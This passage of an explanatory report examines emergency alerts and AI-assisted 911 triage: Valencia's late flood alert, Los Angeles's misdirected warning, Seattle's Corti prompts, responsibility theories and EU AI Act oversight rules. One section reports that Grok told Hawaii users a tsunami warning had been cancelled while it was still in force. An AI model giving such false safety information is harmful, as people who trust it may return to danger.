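On 29 October 2024, floods killed 229 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government could send an alert to every phone through a system called ES-Alert, and it did so at 8:11 p.m., when most of the victims were already dead. An investigating judge has been taking testimony about the hours before the alert.

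Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies, testified that he proposed an alert at about 5:10 p.m. and again at 5:38 (ARA, *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch*). One of the two technicians who prepared the alert said that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, had ordered them to send nothing until she authorised it (ARA, *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*). Provincial fire chief José Miguel Basset admits raising doubts about the alert at about six but denies delaying it (ARA, *The fire chief during the DANA storm admits he raised doubts*). The head of the emergency call service said that at 6:35 officials were studying an alert. At seven, the central government's delegate told Pradas that the southern suburbs were flooding. According to the delegate, Pradas already knew.

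The technicians were able to send the alert but did not have permission, and the minister who could authorize it was in a meeting with people who disagreed or were unsure. The central government's staff had no such power and could only remind the region that the system existed, according to Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA*. In November 2026 the head of the regional police unit testified that the emergency committee never made clear what measures to take, and that nobody had told the unit about the alert (Marco 2026, *La jefa de la Policía autonómica dice ante la jueza*).

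Passing an unanswered request to a deputy might not have helped, because this committee was responding at length. A rule aimed at this problem could instead require that a technical proposal go out after 20 minutes unless the minister rejects it and writes down why.

It is also uncertain how many people an alert at 5:15 would have saved. By ARA's account of Suárez's testimony, the early version concerned a possible failure of the Forata dam and would have missed the towns along the Poyo ravine, where the flood was deadliest. Diari València reports that the committee's first idea also included the southern suburbs and advice to move to higher floors. *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that the investigating judge has since written that precise alerts were lacking and that telling people to stay inside was wrong for ground floors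 and garages. If the alert had covered the wrong area or given the wrong advice, approving it quickly would have helped much less than the three-hour gap suggests.

For the same reason, handing the decision to software would not have solved the problem by itself. An emergency worker testified that the regional government did not monitor the water level in the ravines, so an automatic trigger would have had no readings to act on. ARA reports that a fault had also disabled 30 of the 120 emergency phone lines, so a system that judged the danger by the number of calls would have underestimated it.

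When another storm hit the region in October 2026, the same government sent six alerts and held four committee meetings, starting two days before the floods. These numbers come from *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026), an article in El Plural, a progressive outlet that used them to attack the former regional president. They still show that officials can act early with the powers they already had in 2024. It is harder to predict how residents will respond if every large storm brings six alerts.

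### Los Angeles County, 2025: too late in one place and too wide in another

Both kinds of failure happened in Los Angeles County within two days. The Eaton fire started on the evening of 7 January 2025, and eastern Altadena received evacuation orders that night. West Altadena, where nearly all of the deaths occurred, received its first order at about 3:25 the next morning, roughly nine hours after the fire began. The consultancy McChrystal Group reviewed the response for the county and found that its policies on evacuation alerts were outdated and unclear about which agency was responsible for what. Fire and sheriff's commanders decided on evacuations, and the county's emergency office wrote and sent the messages, so a decision had to pass through several people while the fire was spreading.

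On 9 January, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for people near a different fire, and it reached almost all of its roughly ten million residents. The operator had marked the correct area. According to a report from Representative Robert Garcia's office, the software probably lost the outline because of a network disruption and then used the whole county. A second officer who checked the text would have found nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the officer would have needed to see the area the software was about to use, ideally with the number of people in it, because an alert to 9.9 million people would be hard to approve by accident.

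The text made things worse because it referred to a warning "in your area" without naming a place. Someone 60 km from the fire could not tell from the message that it was meant for others.

### Asking a chatbot

People who get a vague or frightening alert look for more information, and some ask a chatbot. In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to a tsunami warning for Hawaii. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told some users that the warning had been cancelled when it was still in force.

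Tsunami warnings are difficult for a chatbot because the right answer changes within minutes and differs from one coast to the next. A genuine post about a cancellation may concern another region or an earlier hour. If the chatbot merges several such posts into one answer, it can lose the time and place of each, as can happen when software merges emergency calls.

Officials also have even less control over chatbot answers than over Google's earthquake alerts. The Brazilian network could contradict the false earthquake alert because everybody had received the same one. A chatbot answers each person separately, so the agency that issued a warning may never learn that a thousand people have read that it is over. The agency cannot cancel those answers, and the company can correct the next answer more easily than it can reach someone who has already closed the app and gone back to the beach.

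If a chatbot wrongly reports that a warning is still in force, a family spends a few more hours on a hill, but if it wrongly reports that the warning has ended, they may drown. A company could reasonably forbid its chatbot from saying that a warning has ended unless it is repeating the official notice, with the issuing agency, the area and the time. This rule would sometimes keep people away from home longer than necessary. It would also work only if agencies publish notices that software can read reliably, and if the chatbot recognises that the question is about an active emergency.

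### What residents can check, correct or refuse

Residents decide whether to follow a warning, though they have no part in approving it. For an earthquake alert they have to decide within seconds, so they need to know beforehand what the sound means. Mostafa Mousavi, who works on Google's alerts, makes this point in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026). Videos from Venezuela show people rushing outside after the alert, while most agencies advise people to drop, take cover and hold on. Which is safer depends partly on what the building is made of, and a phone doesn't have that information.

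People may have time to check a missile or flood warning, if the channels for checking work. In Hawaii, many people phoned the agency, and some calls did not get through. A warning that names the sender, the place and the time lets people judge whether it concerns them. An independent second source, such as Brazil's seismic network, lets them confirm it.

People can easily opt out of phone warnings. Android users can turn off earthquake alerts in the settings, and Americans can turn off most emergency alerts. But someone who does this after a false alarm also won't get the next real warning on their phone, because no setting reduces only the false alarms.

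People whom a warning system failed to warn have the hardest time correcting it. Google asks for feedback inside the alert, and 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents called the alerts very helpful. Mousavi acknowledges that this survey includes only people who received an alert. The millions in Türkiye who should have received one in 2023 had no alert through which to give feedback. To hear from them, an operator would have to contact people in the shaken area afterwards and ask whether they had received an alert, as the BBC's reporters did on foot.

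## How responsibility is divided

Several people contributed to Valencia's late flood alert, which involved no AI. When software recommends part of a decision, the people who built the software, bought it and chose its settings also contribute to that decision, though most of them are elsewhere during the emergency.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by what they contributed, what they could have known and whether they were free to act differently. He rejected two common alternatives. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish people for things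 they could neither know about nor change, and blaming the whole organisation treats an employee who objected like the one who caused the harm.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns, perhaps nobody could have predicted a particular harmful action, and then blaming anyone for it seems unfair.

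The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a technical system absorbs the blame and so protects the system. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out when the system sent a valve the command to close, but the valve had stuck open.

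An agency would need a different remedy for each problem. In the problem of many hands, the responsible people exist, and good records can help identify them. Records cannot close a responsibility gap, because they would only show that nobody foresaw the harm. In a moral crumple zone, investigators quickly find someone to blame, so before closing the case the agency has to ask what that person could see and change.

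### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's case is unusually well documented, largely because of one newspaper reporter's work. In February 2022 the city's fire department, which handles 911 medical calls, began transferring callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), which provides most of the city's basic ambulance transport, runs this nurse line. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber or order an ambulance. At the launch, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) said dispatchers would be able to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year.

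The department also changed AMR's contract that year. AMR had faced penalties when its 911 ambulances arrived late, but the new terms exempted ambulances that a nurse had ordered, and the city stopped tracking how long those callers waited. Lisa Herbold, who then chaired the city council's public safety committee, told Beekman that she had not known about this and would have objected (*Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*). A former deputy mayor had not known either. The fire department says that long-term contracts like this do not normally need the council's approval.

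On 8 April 2022, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan called 911 with severe knee pain, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. Hogan told the nurse that she could not walk, eat or get to the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called 911 four more times that evening, and dispatchers told her to keep waiting. When she mentioned her congestive heart failure, one of them replied, "We are not going to play that game." The ambulance arrived more than ten hours after her first call. By then she no longer answered her phone, and the crew left after three minutes. Her death became known six weeks later.

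The fire department began using live AI prompts 20 months after this call, so the prompts played no part in it. The case is still relevant because it shows what could happen to a transferred caller under contract terms that remained in force when the prompts came into use.

Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR. Both denied that the wait had caused her death, as Beekman (2026) reports in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*. Nobody had performed an autopsy, and phone records show a few calls from her phone about two days later. The judge refused to dismiss the case, found that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care, and did not rule out that the city was responsible for its contractor's actions. In the summer of 2026 the estate dropped the city from the lawsuit and settled with AMR a few hours later. AMR also paid for the city's defence. The terms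 are confidential, but state law would have required the city to disclose any settlement it made.

### The AI prompts

Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has analysed all of the department's 911 medical calls while the caller is speaking. (Corti's software also looked for cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen trial.) If a call seems suitable for the nurse line, the software suggests a transfer on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can ignore the suggestion without penalty, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation published in June.

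In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%. The figure does not measure whether the additional transfers were right for the patients. It is also weak evidence of the prompts' effect, because the department's call load was rising too and there was no comparison group of dispatchers without prompts.

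Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he reported that they did not. Transfers can increase overall while the differences between dispatchers persist. For example, if two dispatchers take 1,000 calls each and transfer 50 and 150 callers, a 32% increase for both would raise those numbers to 66 and 198, widening the gap from 100 callers to 132. Whether a caller gets an ambulance with a time limit would still depend a lot on which dispatcher answers.

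Callers knew nothing about the AI. The department confirmed its use in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper started asking, and had no figures to share on whether it helped patients. The city had not assessed the AI under its surveillance ordinance. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, concerns a different Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. In that pilot, crews tell patients about the software beforehand and do not use it if they object, a choice the same patients did not have about the AI used when they called 911.

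This is roughly how the work was divided in 2026:

| Task | Who does it | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules for transfers | Fire department | It had no figures on how the AI affects patients |
| Produce the prompt | Corti's software | Dispatchers are free to ignore it |
| See the prompt | Dispatcher | Callers did not know that it existed |
| Decide on the transfer | Dispatcher | The wait afterwards is outside the dispatcher's control |
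| Order an ambulance | AMR's nurse | The city sets no time limit for it |
| Track the wait | AMR, according to the fire chief | The city does not collect the data |
| Answer for harm | Unsettled | AMR settled the Hogan case, but the judge found that the city had a duty of care |

Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that the department had taken a conservative approach to AI in live calls. A Corti spokesperson likewise wrote that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that Corti's role is to support their work, "not replace or override clinical judgment". Corti also said that the rise in transfers was in line with those protocols. Lombard promised that the department would be open about its use of AI from now on.

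### Which account fits Seattle

The problem of many hands fits this case best. AMR can point to a contract that allowed the long wait, and Corti can point to the dispatcher. The dispatcher can point to the protocols and to a nurse who took over the call. Council members can say that nobody asked them. According to The Urbanist, Seattle's chief technology officer is responsible for enforcing the city's AI policy, and Corti's audio analysis was one of the city's completed pilots, so at least one more office could have asked questions.

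But this problem existed in 2022, when no AI was prompting anyone. The prompts added another contributor. If they caused even part of the increase, they also sent more people to a service whose delays the city could not see.

Seattle is a poor example of a responsibility gap. People made the more important choices, and the consequences were foreseeable, even if nobody can predict whether a particular combination of words and tone will trigger a prompt. People could see without knowing machine learning that ambulances without a time limit may arrive late, and that a city that does not track waits will not notice. In 2019 a technology officer in the city government warned the fire department that the software might be biased, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports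 that this advice "apparently went almost nowhere". The warning covered accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The department would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of testing for bias, though the warning does not prove that the prompts are biased.

Seattle has some of the conditions for a moral crumple zone, but so far there is no reported case of a dispatcher taking the blame for a prompt. The statements from the department and Corti are accurate about who makes the final decision, but they also direct attention to the dispatcher if a transfer goes badly. The dispatcher did not choose when the prompts appear, has a few seconds to assess one, and cannot limit the wait that follows. But dispatchers can ignore the prompts, and their differing transfer rates suggest that they do not all simply follow them. Hogan's estate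 also sued two organisations, and the company paid.

The idea also should not excuse everyone who works close to the caller. The dispatcher who dismissed Hogan's heart condition had heard her mention it and could have responded differently, whatever the contract allowed.

### What Seattle has done since

At a council committee meeting in September 2026, fire chief Harold Scoggins again said that dispatchers make the final decision. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a gap in oversight, saying "We're not tracking those calls". Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that Scoggins said tracking was up to AMR because these callers were "now out of our system". Committee chair Bob Kettle replied that residents would not see it that way, since AMR works for the city.

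Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. When asked about changing the contract early, Scoggins said, "We haven't asked that question. We can ask that question." The council could have obtained this information much more easily before the city signed.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program. After the 2019 warning became public in November 2026, experts called on the department to suspend the program until there is a public evaluation. Sayre had talked in 2025 about extending the prompts to more serious calls. The case for waiting is stronger for those calls, since a wrong transfer could do more harm.

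### When software narrows the choice

Seattle's dispatchers can still choose either option when a prompt appears. Other systems remove options the software classifies as unsafe, which could prevent mistakes but also leave the person responsible for less. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how removing options affects how responsible people feel.

They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274, who watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on their group, they could choose from any of the six actions, or only from the four, two or one that a simulated AI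 had not greyed out.

In the first nine videos, the AI removed only unsuitable actions, so the best action was always available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions. A designer could therefore remove several bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

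In this experiment, removing options improved decisions only when the software left people a single action, and therefore no choice. People with two actions did no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required when only one action is left, which seems a fair question. If a person is there only to press the one available button, an agency should probably automate the step and name someone else to answer for it.

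The results on the AI's own responsibility are less clear. According to the abstract, participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one action and six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. Participants rated the AI and its developer about equally responsible, although most philosophical accounts hold that a computer system cannot be morally responsible. People who believe that the AI shares moral responsibility may also wrongly assume that it has weighed moral considerations.

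Part of the main result may have another explanation. People with one action chose correctly more often, so they saw fewer crashes in the first nine videos. They may have felt less responsible partly because less had gone wrong. The participants were not experts, and no real drone or person was at risk. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that deployed the AI, which in Seattle would be the fire department.

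How responsible people feel also doesn't reliably reflect how much control they had. Participants answered the questions right after a crash that no available action could have prevented, yet those with several actions felt more responsible than those with one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices. An evacuation screen that offers "approve" and a second, obviously bad option might make the duty officer feel responsible without giving them any more control.

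### Giving each duty to someone who can perform it

A better approach is to start with the duties and assign each one to someone with the power, information and time to perform it. This follows Thompson in judging people individually, and the three conditions are close to those that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. If someone lacks one of the three, the agency should supply it or move the duty to another person rather than rely on a job description.

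For Seattle, the result might look like this:

| Duty | Who would hold it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules for prompts | Fire department's medical director | Error rates for different groups of callers, and the authority to change or stop the prompts |
| Decide on each transfer | Dispatcher | The reason for the prompt, the current wait for a nurse-ordered ambulance, and freedom to refuse |
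| Follow up until help arrives | AMR's nurse supervisor | A live list of late ambulances, and the power to upgrade a call |
| Monitor waits for all callers | A named city official | AMR's data, and penalties in the contract |
| Find and report faults in the model | Corti | Feedback on transfers that went wrong |
| Explain and compensate harm | The city | The right to recover costs from its contractors |

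Parts of this already exist elsewhere. Some cities with nurse lines have kept time limits for ambulances that nurses order, and some automatically raise a call's priority when the ambulance is late.

Monitoring the waits would take little time. In 2022 the department expected 8,000 to 10,000 transfers a year, or about 22 to 27 a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take an official roughly two hours a day, and software could do most of the work from the times in AMR's records. But the city lacks the data and the contractual power to demand it. Naming an official as "responsible for waits" without changing the contract would make that official a new crumple zone in place of the dispatch room staff.

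Showing dispatchers the current wait would help them see what a transfer means for the caller, but it would also give them one more thing to read during the call. If they don't have time for it, the medical director could instead set a rule that prompts stop whenever the wait exceeds an hour. That would move part of the decision from the dispatcher to the director, who can make it in advance.

The department would have to record whether a prompt appeared, what the dispatcher did, and when help reached the caller, much as provenance records link a rescue task to the reports behind it. Otherwise, nobody could tell a transfer that followed a prompt from one the dispatcher would have made anyway.

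These duties are harder to assign in a flood. Seattle could write most of them into its contracts with AMR and Corti, but no single body in the flooded county has a contract with every participant. The county can give the duty to look for dropped requests to whoever chose the threshold for its own message filter. It can ask volunteers who run a separate message-sorting bot to do the same, but it cannot make them. It would be more realistic for the county to name an official who stays in contact with the volunteers and checks which requests they have taken on.

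### Does this spread blame too thinly?

When six duties are split among six people or organisations, each may do its part correctly while a caller waits ten hours. A grieving family would then have to find out which of the six failed, and each would have lawyers and a plausible case for blaming the others. Narrow duties might also encourage people to ignore problems that are formally someone else's. On this view, it would be better to make one person at the top answer for everything, because that person would then have a strong reason to make the parts work together.

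This objection is partly right, but it treats responsibility as a fixed amount, so that each person's share shrinks as more people are involved. If the nurse supervisor could have upgraded an overdue call and the medical director knew that such calls were piling up, both may be fully responsible for failing to act. Named duties may also make people more careful, as the experiments on shared monitoring suggest.

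The family's problem is real, though, and the solution is to separate what the organisation owes them from what each person has to do. The city could answer to callers for the whole service, including the parts it buys, and settle afterwards with AMR or Corti who pays what. This seems fair because a 911 caller can't choose the contractor. It would also give the city a financial reason to find out how long people wait. In the Hogan case, AMR's payments spared the city's taxpayers any cost from the lawsuit, and the secret terms left the public with little explanation of what had gone wrong. Compensation is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to explain the failure publicly and have the power to fix its cause.

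A single person at the top can be useful for that last job. The fire chief cannot check every prompt, and blaming the chief for one bad transfer would repeat the mistake that Thompson described. But the chief or the mayor can reasonably answer for whether every duty is assigned and whether those responsible have what they need. If everyone did their job and a caller still waited ten hours, the duties were divided badly, and the chief or the mayor has to change the division.

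## What the law requires of those who use the AI

In Seattle, contracts determined most of what each party owed a caller. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will assign some of these duties by law, including the duty to appoint a competent person to oversee a system. Most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as *high-risk* and fall mainly on two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A company that sells dispatch software is usually the provider, and the control centre that buys it is a deployer.

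### When the rules start

The Act's requirements for the high-risk uses in its Annex III, which include emergency dispatch, do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The requirements do not apply to a system that was on the market before that date and whose design does not change significantly, unless its intended users are public authorities. In that case, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. This grace period covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can go on selling unchanged copies, and a public control centre that buys one in 2029 has until August 2030 to comply. Dispatch software changes often, so a lot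 will depend on which updates count as a significant change in design.

Software that detects cardiac arrests during calls might count as a medical device. If it does, and medical device law also requires an outside assessment, the requirements apply to it from 2 August 2028.

### Which crisis systems count as high-risk

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page give examples of how the Commission reads this. The guidelines are only a draft, but they already settle many common cases. (112 is the European emergency number.)

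| System | Status in the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Ranks 112 calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Forecasts floods or wildfires, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
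| Estimates healing times for managing hospital beds | Outside point 5(d) |
| Shows a commander where casualties are | Covered, but exempt |
| Analyses flood risk so that a commander can position crews in advance | Covered, but exempt |

The second row closely describes the Copenhagen software, which is high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision. Seattle's prompts would probably be high-risk in the EU too, because they classify callers as suitable for a nurse.

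The last two systems are exempt under Article 6(3), which covers some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The provider must still document why the exemption applies and register the system.

A damage map like those made after the earthquakes in Türkiye would probably fall outside point 5(d) or be exempt, as long as it only shows damage. If it also ranked streets for rescue crews, it would probably be high-risk.

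The county's message filter is harder to classify because the Act does not define "emergency calls". The European Commission looks to EU telecoms law, which covers text messages and video sent to an emergency call centre to request help, so a filter that sorts such messages is probably high-risk. A social media post that asks anyone nearby for help is not obviously an emergency call, so a filter for those posts might be high-risk only if it helps decide where crews go.

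Point 5(d) also concerns the dispatch of responders, so it may not cover software that warns residents. A system that decides where to send evacuation crews is probably high-risk, but one that only recommends sending an alert to every phone in an area may not be, even though a wrong alert could endanger just as many people.

Whether a system is high-risk thus depends largely on how directly its output leads to a dispatch. Lawyers can apply that boundary, but some of the hardest errors to notice happen earlier, when software transcribes and merges reports. The European Commission exempts the casualty map because the map presents existing facts without evaluating them for triage, yet merging reports already involves judging which facts matter.

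### What the provider must design for

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
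- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The legal requirement covers the power and knowledge needed for effective oversight, but not whether the overseer is rested or has a conflict of interest. Article 14 also sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of recommendations per person. It does not require a person to approve each action, so a system with a person on the loop could comply.

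Stopping a dispatch system during a flood may not leave it in a "safe state", because hundreds of messages could go unsorted and crews could be unsure whether their tasks still stand. A provider could design the stop so that crews keep their current tasks and staff get the complete list of open requests, including those the filter discarded.

The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because providers only have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, and awareness may not change much. In Skitka's flight experiment, telling students that they had to verify the aid's instructions did not reduce their errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In an emergency centre, the context includes the number of alerts, the length of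 the shift and the calls waiting, and the deployer controls much of that.

Article 14 requires a double check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The rule does not apply to dispatch, so one overseer is enough when sending an ambulance or an evacuation crew.

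### What the deployer must do

Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, says a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A duty officer who can see that a recommendation is bad but needs a manager's permission to reject it arguably lacks the authority. "Support" might include a deputy or a quiet place to work, but Article 26 gives no examples. The Omnibus weakened a more general duty to educate staff about AI, which no longer requires any specific level of knowledge, but left the requirement for overseers unchanged.

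The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Investigations and lawsuits after a disaster can last much longer. Witnesses were still testifying about Valencia's late alert two years after the flood, and Hogan's case took four years to settle. An emergency service would therefore benefit from keeping logs for several years, as far as privacy law allows.

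If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national supervisory authority. The article makes no exception for busy periods, so a control centre needs a way to work without the system.

The rules on serious incidents have a similar practical difficulty, because the deployer's duty to report begins only once it has identified an incident. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. If the county's filter missed a call for help and the caller drowned, that would probably qualify, and the deployer would have to inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. But a centre that never reads a sample of discarded messages may not identify such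 an incident.

Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the AI makes or assists in decisions about them. A dispatcher should not explain this to a caller whose husband has stopped breathing, so a public notice beforehand seems more sensible. Callers in Seattle received neither a public notice nor an explanation during the call.

Finally, public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if one of those risks occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment would be the natural place for the county to record its filter's lower recall for the second language. The deployer sends the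 results to the supervisory authority. Under the Omnibus, the deployer can refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the work.

### One system, three organisations

Suppose several organisations in an EU region share one AI system during a flood. A company sells the system under its own name. The regional control centre uses it to rank 112 calls and recommend crews. The fire service sees the recommendations on its own screens and decides which of its crews will go. A registered volunteer association uses the same list to send out people with boats.

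| Organisation | Likely role | Must it appoint an overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | No, but it must make oversight possible |
| Control centre | Deployer | Yes |
| Fire service | Deployer, because it uses the system to direct its own crews | Yes |
| Volunteer association | Deployer if it chooses its own tasks from the list | Yes, if it is a deployer |

The association's role is the least certain. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A resident who checks the list before taking out their own boat probably fits that exception, but an association that sends out forty people does not fit it well. If the association only carries out tasks that the control centre assigns, the centre, not the association, is using the AI. An informal chat group has no legal personality, so a lawyer would have to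 assess each member separately. The volunteer who started coordinating forty people might have no duties under the Act.

The association may not have to carry out a rights assessment either. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas where private bodies provide public services. It does not mention rescue, but the list is open-ended.

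The system could have three overseers, each appointed by a different organisation. Article 26 does not settle whose override takes precedence and leaves deployers free to organise oversight within the provider's instructions. The three organisations could agree in writing that each overseer controls only their own crews, and that only the control centre's overseer can change shared settings.

Organisations that use the same system should agree to tell each other about faults. If the fire service discovers that the system misses requests in one language, Article 26 requires it to suspend its own use and to inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor. The article does not mention informing other deployers, so the control centre and the volunteers could go on using the system until the provider or the authority contacts them.

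The region can also become the provider, as well as a deployer, if it has the company build the system and puts it into service under its own name. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that it takes careful analysis to determine how much control over outsourced development makes a body the provider. Under Article 25, an organisation also becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

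That last rule could matter on the night of the crisis. Suppose a volunteer connects a general-purpose chatbot to the association's messages, and the fire service starts to send crews according to the chatbot's ranking. Whoever gave the chatbot this purpose may then be the provider of a high-risk dispatch system, with duties that no volunteer could meet overnight. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but the European Union's Omnibus exempts it if it clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

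As a public body, the fire service may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Under Article 46, however, civil protection authorities facing a specific and imminent threat to life may start using a high-risk system before it is authorised, if they request authorisation during or immediately after its use. They must stop using it if authorisation is refused. This exception concerns the assessment that a system normally passes before use, so the fire service should still appoint someone to oversee the system.

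### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act that binds local emergency centres. The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' own AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact.

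Agencies had one year to introduce minimum practices for such systems. They have to test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, ensure suitable human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. If a system falls short, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. FEMA would have to follow these rules if it used AI to decide where to send federal rescue teams, but the flooded county's 911 centre and Seattle's fire department would not have to.

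States have some rules of their own, often for government AI in general. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. A centre that uses an automated AI voice to answer non-emergency calls would have to tell callers so. It would not have to tell them about software that prompts a dispatcher, because callers do not interact with that software. The EU's rule is broader because it also covers AI that only assists in a decision.

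A second Texas law, from 2025, provides for minimum standards for government systems that make consequential decisions or are a controlling factor in them. A vendor could argue that a prompt neither makes nor controls a decision if the dispatcher is free to ignore it. Cities can adopt stricter rules, but these help only if officials apply them. Seattle, for example, has a surveillance ordinance but never reviewed its prompts under it.

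### Immunity

In the United States, the law may protect an emergency service from liability even if the service made a mistake. Many states follow some version of the *public duty doctrine*, under which a duty owed to the public as a whole is not owed to any particular person, so an individual cannot sue over it. Many also have statutes that require proof of more than ordinary carelessness. In California, for example, public bodies and rescue staff who provide emergency services are generally liable only for bad faith or gross negligence.

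The public duty doctrine does not always protect a city from lawsuits over its emergency response. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a woman had called 911 about her husband's heart attack, and the crews went to the wrong building. Washington's Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not block the lawsuit, because the city had to act with reasonable care once it took charge of this particular emergency.

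Technology companies may have some protection from liability too. A federal statute on 911 service gives call centres and their vendors at least as much protection for newer forms of emergency communication as state law gives them for traditional 911 calls. Congress wrote it well before dispatchers had AI prompts, so it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to a company whose software produced bad advice.

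People who have to decide in seconds with poor information should have some protection from liability. Without that protection, dispatchers might follow every prompt because that is easier to defend in court. The case for protection is much weaker when officials had several months to decide, as when they buy a filter without testing it in the languages residents speak. But courts often protect those decisions too, because they consider them policy choices. When a city, a vendor and a dispatcher have each been slightly careless, a family may be unable to prove gross negligence by any of them.

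### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

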